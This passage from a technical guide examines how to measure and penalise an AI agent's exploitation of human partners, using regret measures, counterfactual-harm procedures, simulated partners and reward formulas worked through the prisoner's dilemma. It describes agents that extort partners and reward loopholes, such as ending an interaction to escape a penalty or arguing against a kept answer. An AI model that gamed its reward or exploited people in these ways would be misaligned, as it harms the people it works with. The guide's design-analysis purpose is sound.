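where *e* is the partner's payoff per round at a particular equilibrium of the game played once. To find it, list the Nash equilibria and discard any that another equilibrium beats for both players. The ones left are the Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria. From these, take the one that is worst for the partner.

The measure uses the partner's worst Pareto-optimal equilibrium because the theory assumes that any two members of the population will reach a result about as good as *some* Pareto-optimal equilibrium. Nobody can say in advance which one, so the worst is the most a person can count on from another. If the standard were each player's favourite equilibrium, two people often couldn't both meet it. In Chicken, for example, each player would be entitled to go straight while the other swerves.

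How much protection this gives depends on the game. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) describes an AI that assists in operations as a second surgeon. An experienced and an inexperienced surgeon each get 7 if both work cautiously and 6 if both work at a balanced pace. Both outcomes are equilibria, but the first is better for both surgeons, so *e* is 7. If an AI in the experienced surgeon's role settled for the balanced pace, its partner would get 1 point less than *e* per operation.

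In Chicken, *e* is only 1, the payoff from swerving while the other player goes straight. The opponent-shaping agent taught its partner to swerve, and the partner earned 1.01 points a round, so the agent's altruistic regret was about zero.

Small changes in the definition matter too. The 2024 paper discards an equilibrium only if another is strictly better for both players. The 2025 conference paper also discards it if another is better for one player and no worse for the other. In one of the 2025 paper's games, each player's payoff depends only on the other's move, so every pair of moves is an equilibrium. The AI can give its partner 2 or 4 without changing its own payoff. Under the older definition *e* is 2, so the AI can withhold the extra 2 points without any regret, whereas *e* is 4 under the newer one.

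### What an agent can learn about keeping it low

The proofs assume that people are *consistent* and *compatible*. A person is consistent if, whatever their partner does, they earn nearly as much as they would have by repeating the best single move against the same sequence of partner moves. People are compatible if pairs of them reach a result close to a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. The AI doesn't know its partner's preferences, but it has records of people interacting with one another.

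Consistency alone isn't enough. In the game where the AI can give its partner 2 or 4, suppose the move worth 4 to some partners is worth 2 to others, and vice versa. A partner's own moves may not reveal which payoffs they have. In that case, the AI has to guess even with unlimited records, and if it guesses wrong, the partner gets 2 points instead of 4 in every round.

Compatibility alone is also not enough, because people may recognise one another through a convention, such as a particular sequence of opening moves, and refuse to cooperate with anyone who gets it wrong. The AI then has to learn the convention almost perfectly, and the number of records it needs grows exponentially with the convention's length. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that a similar limit remains in the worst case even when both assumptions hold.

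Their positive result concerns imitate-then-commit, in which the agent first copies how people behave and then settles on a fixed mix of moves. At the end of the imitation phase, the agent picks one of its partner's past moves at random, with odds that match how often the partner made it. From then on, the agent plays its own moves in the same proportions as it did when the partner made that move. If the partner kept making that move, they would receive on average what they received during the imitation phase. The partner's best reply must bring at least as much, and a consistent partner comes close to finding it.

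So the agent has to imitate people only briefly, which greatly reduces the data it needs. With two possible moves, each extra round of imitation multiplies the data the guarantee requires by about four. Imitating people for five rounds may therefore be feasible even though a hundred rounds is not. None of the three researchers' papers tests the method with people.

This comparison works badly in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the game played once, so it is Pareto-optimal among equilibria and *e* is 1. For the ten rounds above, altruistic regret is 10 − 18 = −8, and the agent passes easily. Worse, the assumptions lead to defection. Defecting always earns at least 1 point more than cooperating against the same move, so a consistent person almost never cooperates. An agent that imitated such people would learn to defect and commit to defecting. Its altruistic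 regret would be zero, even though each player would earn 10 points when 30 were possible.

Real people often cooperate in this game, and the theory's guarantee doesn't cover partners who do, although they are the easiest to exploit. The person in the example scored 18 points but would have scored 34 by always defecting against the same moves, so they are far from consistent.

Repeating the game does not solve the problem. When the game is likely enough to continue, almost every possible pair of average payoffs above 1 point a round can occur in an equilibrium, a standard result called the folk theorem. In one of these equilibria, the partner always cooperates and the agent defects in nearly two rounds out of three. The partner gets just over 1 point a round, and no other equilibrium is better for both players. Because the definition uses the worst such equilibrium, *e* stays close to 1.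 A designer who wants to protect cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma has to drop the equilibrium requirement and compare the partner's result with the payoff from mutual cooperation.

### Counterfactual harm in joint decisions

When an AI system advises someone on a question with a right answer, it is easier to establish how well the person would have done alone. In *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) limit how often the AI undermines a person who was already right.

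In their procedure, the person proposes a set of possible answers, the AI responds with its own set, and they may repeat this for several rounds. In the version they tested, counterfactual harm occurs if the person's latest set contains the right answer and the AI's response leaves it out. Users can choose a different condition for the person's sets, such as containing the right answer two rounds in a row or at least once. A second error, a failure of *complementarity*, occurs if the person's final set lacks the right answer and the AI doesn't supply it.

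The AI gives each possible answer a probability. It keeps an answer from the person's set if 1 minus that probability is no more than a threshold τ, and uses a separate threshold for answers the person did not propose. With τ = 0.7, for example, it keeps any of the person's answers that it considers at least 30% likely. After each problem, the right answer comes out and the procedure adjusts the threshold:

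new τ = max(0, τ + η × (*E* − ε)).

*E* is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if not, ε is the harm rate the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, each harmful problem raises τ by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes 19 harmless problems to cancel one harmful one, which gives a rate of 1 in 20.

Noorani and colleagues prove that after *T* problems the share with harm is at most

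ε + (1 + η)/(η*T*).

Once τ reaches 1, the AI keeps every answer the person proposed, so harm can't occur and τ stops rising. This means τ can never exceed 1 + η, which limits how far the harmful problems can outnumber their allowance. With the values above, the limit is 16% after 100 problems and 6.1% after 1,000. This proof needs no assumptions about how people behave or how good the AI is.

The limit applies to all problems, including those where the person never had the right answer, so the guarantee is weaker than it may sound. If people are right in only a fifth of cases, a 5% limit allows the AI to drop a quarter of their right answers. When harm is rarer than ε, the procedure lowers the threshold and the AI drops more answers, so the rate of harm tends to rise toward the limit.

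To test the procedure, Noorani and colleagues had 50 people count shapes in cluttered pictures, with 20 trials each. Participants saw each picture for one second, guessed a range of three whole numbers, and got a response from an AI that had seen a degraded copy. They then saw the picture again for half a second and revised their guess. Each person was randomly assigned one of three assistants. Two had a harm target of 5%, with targets of 50% and 70% for failures of complementarity. The third had a harm target of 30% and a complementarity failure target of 50%. Graphs of the running average violation rates show them settling near the targets, but there is no table of final values. A simulation in which one language model played a doctor and another advised it gave similar curves.

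The harm affected whether people kept their right answers. With one of the stricter assistants, participants who began with the right answer gave it up in 35.3% of trials with a harm error and 5.1% of trials without one. Difficult pictures may have caused some of this difference by confusing both the person and the AI. The comparison between randomly assigned assistants is better evidence, and it also found that people gave up right answers more often when the harm target was looser.

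In terms of the four standards, this is a version of what the partner gets alone, with a payoff of 1 for having the right answer and 0 otherwise. The procedure works because the right answer becomes known after every problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, nobody learns what the person would have received from a different agent, so the same procedure could control only an estimated rate of shortfalls. Even in joint decisions, the procedure controls only the AI's set of answers. An AI that kept the right answer in its set but argued against it in the accompanying message would commit no violation.

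### Outside options, unequal roles and payoffs that don't compare

**If the partner could go elsewhere,** their result should be compared with the higher of two payoffs: what they would have received there and what they would get from mutual defection. Suppose the person in the example could have earned 2 points a round from another partner. Their comparison payoff rises from 10 to 20, so their 18 points fall short by 2. The payoff available elsewhere should not be the only standard, because it gives the least protection to people with the fewest alternatives.

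The outside option needs to cover the same period as the interaction. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) models two people and an AI that provides a better service than either of them. When the two people buy from each other, the money passes back and forth, so they can keep buying. The AI spends whatever it receives on its own services, so a person who buys from it gets one good service and then has no money left. The model has an equilibrium in which both people avoid the AI for this reason. A comparison that covered only the first purchase would show the AI making its customer better off.

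It also matters when the comparison starts. Çelikok et al. imagine a team leader who spends weeks teaching an assistant how to communicate with her colleagues, then abandons it because it keeps getting this wrong. A comparison that started on the day she abandoned it would leave out the weeks she lost teaching it.

**If the roles are unequal,** an equal split is a misleading comparison. For example, if the agent supplies most of the equipment, mutual cooperation might pay it 6 points a round and the person 3. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, the agent has 60 points and the person has 30. An equal split would give each 45, so the person appears to be 15 points short even though nobody defected. Comparing the person's result with the payoff from mutual cooperation in the same roles shows no shortfall.

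A typical human can also serve as the standard, provided that human faces the agent's actual constraints. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle, injuring its driver, Bob. He argues that he would have found a better way out if the car had alerted him. But he had up to 10 seconds to respond to an alert and the crash was 8 seconds away, so a comparison in which he takes over in time may assume something that was never possible.

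Role also affects how people behave. In the experiment where one player could replace partners, some players used that power to extort and others didn't. Averaging the two groups would include some extortion in the standard, so a designer is better off basing it on the players who didn't extort.

**If payoffs can't be compared between the parties,** the reward rule should compare the person's result only with other results for the same person. Suppose the person's payoffs are recorded in units a tenth of the size, so that 18 points become 180. The comparison payoffs become 100 for mutual defection, 300 for mutual cooperation and 150 for the typical human, and those verdicts stay the same. But the equal split is now half of 218, or 109, so the person goes from 10 points short of it to 71 ahead.

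A designer who still wants to judge how the two sides divide the gains can measure each side's payoff on its own scale, from 0% at mutual defection to 100% at mutual cooperation. In the example, the person reached 40% and the agent 140%. Changing the units doesn't alter these percentages, but comparing them assumes that moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation matters equally to both sides.

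## Simulate the partner and run the comparison

To estimate what a person would have received from an agent that behaved differently, the designer has to simulate the person, in five steps.

1. Model the partner. The model is a policy that gives the odds of each action the person might take, including in situations that never arose.
2. Choose a reference policy for the agent, such as "cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move". Let it play the simulated partner from the first round up to the present one. Each such run is a rollout.
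3. Repeat the rollout many times and average the simulated partner's totals. This average is the comparison payoff.
4. Subtract the person's actual cumulative payoff. If the result is positive, it is the shortfall.
5. Act on the shortfall. A decision rule can make the agent cooperate until the shortfall is gone, and a reward rule can deduct points for it during training.

A simulated partner that always cooperates gets 30 points in ten rounds with the reference policy. If the real person also always cooperates but the agent defects twice, the person gets 24 points, a shortfall of 6.

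When the model involves chance, rollouts differ. If the reference policy is a person who tosses a coin every round, a steady cooperator's ten-round total averages 15 points, with a standard deviation of nearly 5. Running a hundred rollouts reduces the typical error of the average to about half a point, but running more rollouts doesn't correct errors in the model itself.

Chance is also a reason to set the threshold for action somewhat below the estimate, because even a fairly treated person will often fall a little below the average.

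### Checks that guard the agent

Two early versions of this procedure protect the agent rather than its partner. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer built an agent that monitors its own payoff. They trained a cooperative policy, rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs, and a selfish policy, rewarded with only the player's own payoff. They then used rollouts to estimate what the agent would earn if both players cooperated and what it would earn by cooperating with a selfish partner, and set a threshold between the two amounts. The agent follows the cooperative policy while its cumulative payoff is at or above the threshold, and the selfish policy otherwise.

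In the prisoner's dilemma, the two amounts are 3 and 0 points a round, so a threshold nine-tenths of the way from 0 to 3 is 2.7 points a round. If the partner defects in the first round and cooperates from then on, the agent has 0 points after the first round, below the threshold of 2.7, so it defects in the second. It then has 5 points, still below the threshold of 5.4, so it defects in the third. That brings it to 10 points, above the threshold of 8.1, and it returns to cooperation. The partner has 5 points by then. Mutual cooperation would have given each player 9 points, so a check meant to protect the agent has left it 1 point better off and its partner 4 points worse off.

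The agent doesn't need to see what its partner does. In one test, a fishing game, each player sees only one side of a lake. Young fish swim to the other side and grow more valuable, so catching them early deprives the other player, who is out of sight. In another test, a version of Pong, a player who scored gained 1 point and the other player lost 2. The agents kept cooperating with cooperative partners and stopped cooperating with selfish ones. The comparison worked less well in a riskier version of Pong, where the loss was rarer but larger, because a run of luck can then make a selfish partner look cooperative or a cooperative one look selfish.

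*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) introduced approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which evaluates the partner's actions instead. After each action, the agent uses rollouts to estimate how much more the partner can expect to earn than if they had taken the cooperative action, and adds the difference to a running tally. When the tally passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly until the partner loses more than they gained, then cooperates again.

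In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points. In each round of mutual defection, the partner loses 2 points compared with mutual cooperation. One round of punishment therefore only cancels the gain, and two rounds make the defection unprofitable. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in the same kind of Pong and in Coins, a game where two players move around a grid to collect coins of two colours. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The agents kept cooperating with each other and were hard to exploit.

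### A baseline learned during play

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) note in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* that approximate Markov tit-for-tat needs a fully cooperative policy in advance. Their own agent, the Reciprocator, learns a baseline from past play, which is the reward a player could expect if the other player chose an action with its usual odds. An action's influence is the reward the affected player can expect after that action, minus this baseline.

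The Reciprocator keeps a balance of these influences:

new balance = old balance + partner's influence on the agent − agent's influence on the partner.

Its reward is its own payoff plus a bonus:

bonus = old balance × agent's influence on the partner.

If the partner has done more for the agent than the agent has for the partner, the balance is positive and the agent earns a bonus for helping the partner. If the balance is negative, the agent earns a bonus for harming the partner. Each repayment moves the balance towards zero, so the agent doesn't keep rewarding or punishing for ever.

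Suppose two players each cooperate half the time, and only the current round's payoffs count. The agent defects on a cooperating partner. The partner gets 0 instead of the expected 1.5, so the agent's influence is −1.5. The agent gets 5 instead of the expected 3, so the partner's influence is 2. The balance is 3.5 in the partner's favour. If the partner cooperates again, the agent earns a bonus of 5.25 for cooperating or loses 5.25 for defecting, which far outweighs the 2 points it would gain by defecting. If the partner had defected on the agent instead, the same calculation would give the agent a bonus for defecting back.

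The Reciprocator protects both itself and its partner from exploitation, at least in part. Zhou and colleagues tested it against a naive learner, which maximises its own payoff, and measured payoffs in years of prison. The naive learner averaged 1.06 years against the Reciprocator and 1.88 against M-FOS, an opponent-shaping agent that often learned to extort. Two naive learners playing each other got 1.98 years each. When the Reciprocator faced M-FOS, it averaged 1.06 years and M-FOS 0.98, so M-FOS extorted it only slightly.

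In Coins, the Reciprocator led a naive learner to collect mostly coins of the learner's own colour, whereas M-FOS kept its advantage by reaching the coins before the learner could. Two Reciprocators averaged about 8 points each per 32 steps, compared with a reported 2 for a version of LOLA that had to model its opponent. All the partners were learning algorithms. The method also assumes that the agent can observe its partner's payoffs, which it often can't do when the partner is a person.

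The learned baseline also has a weakness that matters for protecting people. As a partner's behaviour becomes predictable, their influence shrinks to zero because the baseline already predicts what they do, so someone who cooperates every time earns no further credit for it. For this reason, the Reciprocator went through spells of defecting on naive learners in longer simulated games. Its defections then gave it a negative influence, which turned its bonus into a penalty, and it went back to cooperating. But if an agent settled into defecting every time, the baseline would learn to predict that too, and further defections would add nothing to what it owed.

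Zhou and colleagues update the baseline slowly, using play from many earlier games. If it updated quickly, an opponent could lower it by behaving badly for a while, then get credit for returning to normal.

### Raising a person above a baseline

Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain compares the human's results with a baseline and rewards the agent for improving them. Gao, Liu and colleagues developed it in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024) for Honor of Kings, a video game played by two teams of five. They started with Wukong, an agent trained only to win.

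Simply adding the human's score to the agent's reward gave the agent points whenever the human did well, even if the agent had contributed nothing. In simulation, an agent with this reward followed its human teammate around for the whole game, and its team won far less often.

Gao and colleagues therefore separated what the agent added from what the human would have achieved anyway. They first paired the original agent with a simulated human and trained a neural network to predict, from any point in the game, the human's future score. This prediction is the baseline, and they froze it. They then trained the agent further. The human's gain from an action is their return after it minus the baseline, and the training signal is

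agent's own advantage + α × (human's gain − typical positive gain).

The agent's own advantage is how much better the action served its original goal than expected. Another network, trained only on cases where the human gained, estimates the typical positive gain. α was 2. Suppose the baseline is 10 and the typical positive gain is 4. An action that leaves the human with 16 adds 2α to the signal. One that leaves them with 12 subtracts 2α, even though they are better off than at baseline, and one that leaves them with 8 subtracts 6α. The agent therefore learns to prefer actions that help the human more than its helpful actions usually do.

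In a trial with people, 30 experienced players each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates. Half of the players ranked in the top 1% and half in the top 30%. Nobody knew which type of agent they had. The players had earlier named the personal goals they cared about most, such as a high score for "most valuable player" (MVP) and spectacular moments.

| Players' average result | Top 1%, original agent | Top 1%, retrained agent | Top 30%, original agent | Top 30%, retrained agent |
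|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.1 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Share of team fights joined | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources collected | 5.3 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.8 |
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Gaming experience, rated 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |

With the retrained agent, the weaker group did better on all four personal goals than the stronger group had done with the original. The win percentages are consistent with 150 matches per agent in each group, so the drops in win rate amount to 8 wins and 6 wins. That could be chance, but the win rate also fell slightly in simulation, where each agent played 10,000 games. People clearly preferred the new agent, but a win earned the player an extra $2, so if the drop is real, the new agent cost them around 10 cents a match. Whether it is better for people therefore depends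 on what the designer records as their payoff.

It's good evidence that a comparison based on a simulated human can improve how an agent treats real ones. But the baseline is the person's result with the original agent, which may not have been fair. The weaker players rated their gaming experience with the original agent 2.40, on a scale where 3 meant about as good as playing with human teammates. In the prisoner's dilemma, an original agent that always defected would leave a steady cooperator with nothing. A new agent that left the same person with 9 points after ten rounds would show a gain of 9, even though mutual cooperation would have given them 30.

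### Turning the check round

A rule against exploitation needs to compare the partner's payoff with a standard that doesn't depend on how badly an earlier agent behaved. The closest published rule is in *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), where an agent works first and other people or agents use the same environment afterwards. In one of the paper's test worlds, agents build things with tools from a shared shed and need a key to enter the factory. An agent that leaves the key in the wrong place makes the next worker's job harder.

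When the agent finishes, its reward includes a term for each possible successor:

the smaller of (successor's expected return now, successor's expected return at the start).

If a successor could have expected 20 points when the agent started and can now expect 14, the term falls from 20 to 14. If they can now expect 26, it stays at 20, so the agent gains nothing by helping. The designer weights each term by how likely that successor is, then adds the terms. If each term stands for a different person, benefits to one don't cancel losses to another. But an agent can still harm someone and then do them just enough good to make up for it.

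The adjustment comes only when the agent finishes. This could create another loophole, because an agent facing a large penalty might do better never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step carries a negative reward, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and at least one policy is certain to finish.

This rule counts only what others can expect in future, not what a partner has already received or lost while working alongside the agent. For agents that act at the same time, the paper proposes adding a fraction of the others' rewards to the agent's own, without any comparison.

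A designer can fill the gap by turning consequentialist conditional cooperation round, so that the agent checks its partner's cumulative payoff instead of its own. What follows is a construction and not a tested algorithm. With a threshold of 2.7 points a round, the shortfall after *t* rounds is

max(0, 2.7*t* − partner's cumulative payoff),

and the agent has to cooperate whenever the shortfall is above zero.

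Suppose the agent defects on a cooperator in the first two rounds. The partner then has 0 points and the threshold is 5.4, so the shortfall is 5.4. If the agent cooperates from then on, the partner gets 3 points a round while the threshold rises by 2.7, so the shortfall shrinks by only 0.3 points a round. Cooperation alone takes 18 rounds to close it, and after 20 rounds in total, the partner's score and the threshold are both 54.

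If the interaction ends after ten rounds, the partner is still 3 points short. The agent can't speed up the recovery, because a partner who cooperates can earn at most 3 points a round. The partner could earn 5 points a round by defecting on the agent, which would close the shortfall in three rounds, but a steady cooperator won't do that. In settings where the agent can transfer points directly to its partner, returning 5.4 points would close the shortfall at once.

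Repair is so slow that checking before each move makes more sense. The agent may then defect only if the partner's payoff would still be at or above the threshold afterwards, assuming the partner cooperates. If the partner always cooperates, the agent must cooperate for nine rounds before each defection, and it averages 3.2 points a round while the partner averages 2.7. An agent can therefore take the full margin that designers allow for chance without breaking the rule. A threshold of 2.9 would permit only one defection in 30 rounds, but it would also raise more false alarms in a noisier setting.

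### Who caused the shortfall

A partner can fall below the threshold without being exploited. Suppose the partner always defects, and the agent cooperates first, then copies the partner's previous move. After ten rounds, the partner has 14 points and the agent has 9. The partner is 13 points below the threshold of 27, entirely because of their own choices.

Under the reversed rule, the agent has to cooperate whenever its partner is below the threshold and copy them otherwise. Against a partner who always defects, it would cooperate in rounds 1, 4, 6 and 9. The defector would end with 26 points and the agent with 6. In effect, the rule guarantees nearly 2.7 points a round to anyone who refuses to cooperate.

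Checking whether the agent also gained is a simple precaution, and an agent with 9 points did not gain. But this check doesn't measure how much of a partner's loss the agent caused.

Research on side effects has dealt with a similar problem. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) explains that comparing the present with the starting state can penalise an agent for changes it didn't cause. The rule in *Be Considerate* has this flaw. If a storm damages the workshop while the agent is in it, the next worker's prospects fall and so does the agent's reward. An alternative is to compare the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The 2025 paper's method is a stepwise version that compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then not penalised for doing nothing, and is penalised only once for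 each action.

In a repeated game, there is no neutral way to do nothing, so the designer needs a default policy. Copying the partner's last move is a reasonable choice. An agent that punishes a defector by copying them is following the default, so it isn't penalized.

But a stepwise comparison that counts only the current round leaves out the partner's reactions. Suppose the agent always defects, and the person cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects for good. After ten rounds, the person has 9 points. In the first round, the default would have given them 3 points instead of 0. In the second, it would have copied their first-round cooperation and given them 5 instead of 1. From the third round on, the default also defects, so the stepwise shortfall stays at 7 points.

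In a full rollout, the simulated partner has no reason to stop cooperating with an agent that follows the default, so it gets 30 points and the shortfall is 21. The extra 14 points come from the breakdown of cooperation that the agent provoked. Replaying the person's recorded moves against an agent that always cooperates would overstate the comparison payoff. The person would get 3 points for the first round and 45 for nine unpunished defections, a total of 48 that this person would never have reached.

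The rollout has to change the agent's policy and let the simulated partner respond with its own. This also treats a persistent defector fairly. A simulated defector gets 14 points against the default policy, the same as the real one received, so the shortfall is zero.

### What a wrong model does to the verdict

The comparison is only as accurate as the model of how the person responds. The person's actual payoff is on record, so any error in the comparison payoff produces an equal error in the shortfall. Suppose the agent and the person both cooperate in every round, but the model predicts that the person would defect on a cooperative agent a fifth of the time. The simulated partner then averages 3.4 points a round, and a threshold at nine-tenths of that is 3.06. The real person gets 3 points a round, so they will always look short-changed, whatever the agent does.

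**Copies of the agent** are the easiest simulated partners to build because they need no human data. However, their behavior reflects the designer's training method and provides no information about the person. Two selfish learners in a prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting on each other, which gives the weak standard of 10 points after ten rounds. Copies trained on the sum of both payoffs cooperate, which gives a comparison payoff of 30.

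**Imitation of human data** comes closer. Gao and colleagues used an existing model trained on records of human play. The model played about as well as the top 1% of players, yet the retrained agent also helped people in the top 30%, so the model didn't have to match the agent's human partners exactly.

Imitation is riskier if the records come from games with an unfair agent. The students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment cooperated about half as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones. Against an agent that copies its last move, a crude model that cooperates at random would average 1.91 points a round at the lower rate (34.2%) and 2.57 at the higher rate (67.7%). A person who received 2.2 points a round would therefore seem well treated compared with the first average but short-changed compared with the second. If designers kept updating the model from the agent's games,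 an agent that treats people badly could lower the standard it is judged by. Gao and colleagues prevented this by freezing the baseline before the agent changed its behaviour.

Matching the average rate of cooperation isn't enough either. These models all cooperate half the time in the records, but they respond differently to an agent that cooperates first and then copies its partner.

| Model of the person | Comparison payoff after ten rounds | A person with 24 points |
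|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin every round | 24.25 | 0.25 short |
| Half of people always cooperate, half always defect | 22 | 2 ahead |
| Copies the agent, and met agents that cooperated half the time | 30 | 6 short |

If the person with 24 points cooperated in all ten rounds while the agent defected in two, their moves can help identify their strategy. Someone tossing a coin would cooperate ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. Someone copying the agent's previous move would have defected after each of the agent's defections, except one in the last round. The person is therefore almost certainly a steady cooperator, for whom the comparison payoff is 30.

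**A varied population** of models makes this kind of updating possible. The designer starts with several types of partner and gives more weight to those that fit the person's behaviour. Gao and colleagues did something similar with a network that takes the human's recent play as input and adjusts both the baseline and the agent's policy. Early on, when the record may fit several types, the designer can look at the range of results. Someone with 18 points would fall short under all three models in the table, but someone with 24 would fall short under only some of them. *Be Considerate* also offers a cautious version of its rule, which judges the agent by the possible successor who would be worst off.

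**Language models** can simulate people without training on records of the game, but the evidence so far is discouraging. A small study, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), compared five small open models with data on people who had played 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. Alibaba's Qwen cooperated every time in both settings. Microsoft's Phi reversed the human pattern, cooperating 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones. Each result comes from a single 100-round trial, so the exact rates are unreliable.

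The differences are still large enough to change the verdict on an agent. A designer might use one of these models to estimate how a typical human in the agent's place would have treated the person. Over ten rounds, a person who always cooperated would get 16.8 points at the human rate for fixed partners, 30 at Qwen's rate and 8.4 at Phi's. If the agent defected four times, the person would get 18 points, which is 1.2 more than the human standard, 12 fewer than Qwen's and 9.6 more than Phi's.

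Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, ran a larger comparison. They placed language models in a copy of an experiment in which about 600 people at a time played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Of nine open models, a version of Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the human results. Cooperation among its agents fell over the early rounds and then levelled off, as it did among people. But the agents adjusted to their neighbours' behaviour differently from people, and how a partner model responds to others matters most in a rollout. Making a fifth of the agents choose at random brought some short-term fluctuations closer to the human data but didn't correct these responses.

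The simulated people were also too alike. When everyone had four fixed neighbours, human participants cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The language model's simulated participants averaged 29.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. Someone who cooperates 70% of the time is about two standard deviations above the human average but about six above the simulated one. Such people are the easiest to exploit, and a population simulated this way would contain almost none of them.

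## Set the weight of the partner's payoff in the reward

A reward rule must set how many points an agent should give up to spare its partner a loss. If the number is too low, training still produces an agent that exploits people. If it is too high, some formulas produce an agent that lets anyone take advantage of it. Designers can add the partner's payoff to the agent's own, penalise any gap between the two payoffs, or penalise the gap only when the partner gets less.

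One round of the prisoner's dilemma is enough to compare these formulas. We first assume that the agent knows what its partner will do and picks the move with the higher reward.

### Where each formula stops exploitation

The simplest formula is a weighted sum:

reward = agent's payoff + *w* × partner's payoff.

Here *w* is the partner weight. If the partner cooperates, the agent's reward is 3 + 3*w* for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so the agent cooperates only if *w* is at least 2/3. If the partner defects, the reward is 5*w* for cooperating and 1 + *w* for defecting, so the agent cooperates if *w* is at least 1/4.

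These thresholds are the reverse of what a designer who wants to protect cooperative people needs. With *w* = 0.5, the agent defects on a cooperator (5 against 4.5) and cooperates with a defector (2.5 against 1.5). This is because the sum includes only the partner's gain and the agent's loss. By cooperating, the agent loses 1 point and gives the partner 4 if the partner defects, but loses 2 and gives 3 if the partner cooperates.

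Inequity aversion penalises gaps instead. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the formula in 1999 to explain how people behave in bargaining and similar games. For two players, it is

reward = agent's payoff − *a* × (how far the agent is behind) − *b* × (how far the agent is ahead).

If the partner cooperates, defecting puts the agent 5 points ahead and gives it a reward of 5 − 5*b*. Cooperating gives 3, so the agent cooperates if *b* is at least 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating gives −5*a* and defecting gives 1, so the agent defects.

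The weight on being behind, *a*, does nothing here to protect the partner, so a designer can set it to zero. A positive *a* gives the agent a reason to lower the payoff of a person who is ahead. The weight on being ahead, *b*, also has side effects. If *b* is above 0.5 and the agent can transfer points, it will give some away when it is ahead to equalize the payoffs. If *b* is above 1, it will destroy its own points to close the gap.

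A shortfall penalty uses the comparison payoff:

reward = agent's payoff − *m* × partner's new shortfall.

Suppose the comparison payoff is what the partner would get if the agent matched their move, which is 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 if they defect. Defecting on a cooperator gives the agent 5 − 3*m*, and cooperating gives 3, so a multiple of 2/3 is enough to remove the gain from defecting. A partner who defects gets at least 1 whatever the agent does, so the agent incurs no penalty for defecting back.

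The two comparison payoffs have to differ. If the designer used 3 for everyone, any multiple above 1/2 would make the agent cooperate with defectors, who would otherwise end up 2 points short of that.

| Reward | Against a cooperator: agent, partner | Against a defector: agent, partner |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Weighted sum, *w* between 1/4 and 2/3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |
| Weighted sum, *w* above 2/3 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
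| Inequity aversion, *b* above 0.4 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Shortfall penalty, *m* above 2/3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

The agent earns 2 fewer points a round with a cooperator under every formula that stops exploitation. Under the weighted sum, it also earns 1 fewer point a round with a defector.

The 2/3 threshold is the agent's gain from exploiting a cooperator divided by the partner's loss, so it changes with the game. When two parties haggle over a price, each point the agent gains is a point its partner loses, so the threshold is 1. Suppose an agent divides 10 points with someone who would accept any split. The agent keeps everything if the partner weight is below 1 and gives everything away if it is above 1. A shortfall penalty with *m* above 1 leaves the partner exactly the comparison payoff. Inequity aversion with *b* above 0.5 produces an even split.

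In practice, the agent doesn't know the partner's move in advance. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, an agent with a shortfall penalty cooperates when *p* is at least 1/(3*m* − 1). With a multiple of 2/3, the agent cooperates only if it is certain that its partner will too. With a multiple of 1, it cooperates when *p* is at least 1/2, and with a multiple of 2, when *p* is at least 1/5. An agent with the weighted sum cooperates when the weight on the partner's payoff is at least (1 + *p*)/(4 − *p*), which rises from 1/4 to 2/3 as *p* goes from 0 to 1.

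### Charge each shortfall once

In a longer interaction, the designer must also decide when to deduct the penalty. Suppose the agent defects on a cooperator in the first of ten rounds and cooperates from then on. The partner is 3 points short after the first round and remains so. If the reward deducts two-thirds of the running shortfall after every round, the agent loses 2 points ten times, or 20 in all. If it defected only in the last round, it would lose just 2 points, although the partner loses 3 either way.

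Penalizing the agent too heavily can also hurt the partner. Suppose the partner is 6 points short, perhaps through bad luck, and the agent can't make up the shortfall. Each round of mutual cooperation then gives the agent a reward of 3 − 4 = −1. If the agent can end the interaction, it will learn to do so, and the partner will lose the 3 points they would have received in each remaining round.

The designer can avoid both problems by deducting *m* times the *change* in the shortfall each round. An increase in the shortfall lowers the agent's reward in the round where it happens, and a later decrease adds the corresponding amount back. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the deductions add up to *m* times the final shortfall, whenever it arose. This encourages the agent to repair a shortfall, but it can't gain by causing one just to repair it.

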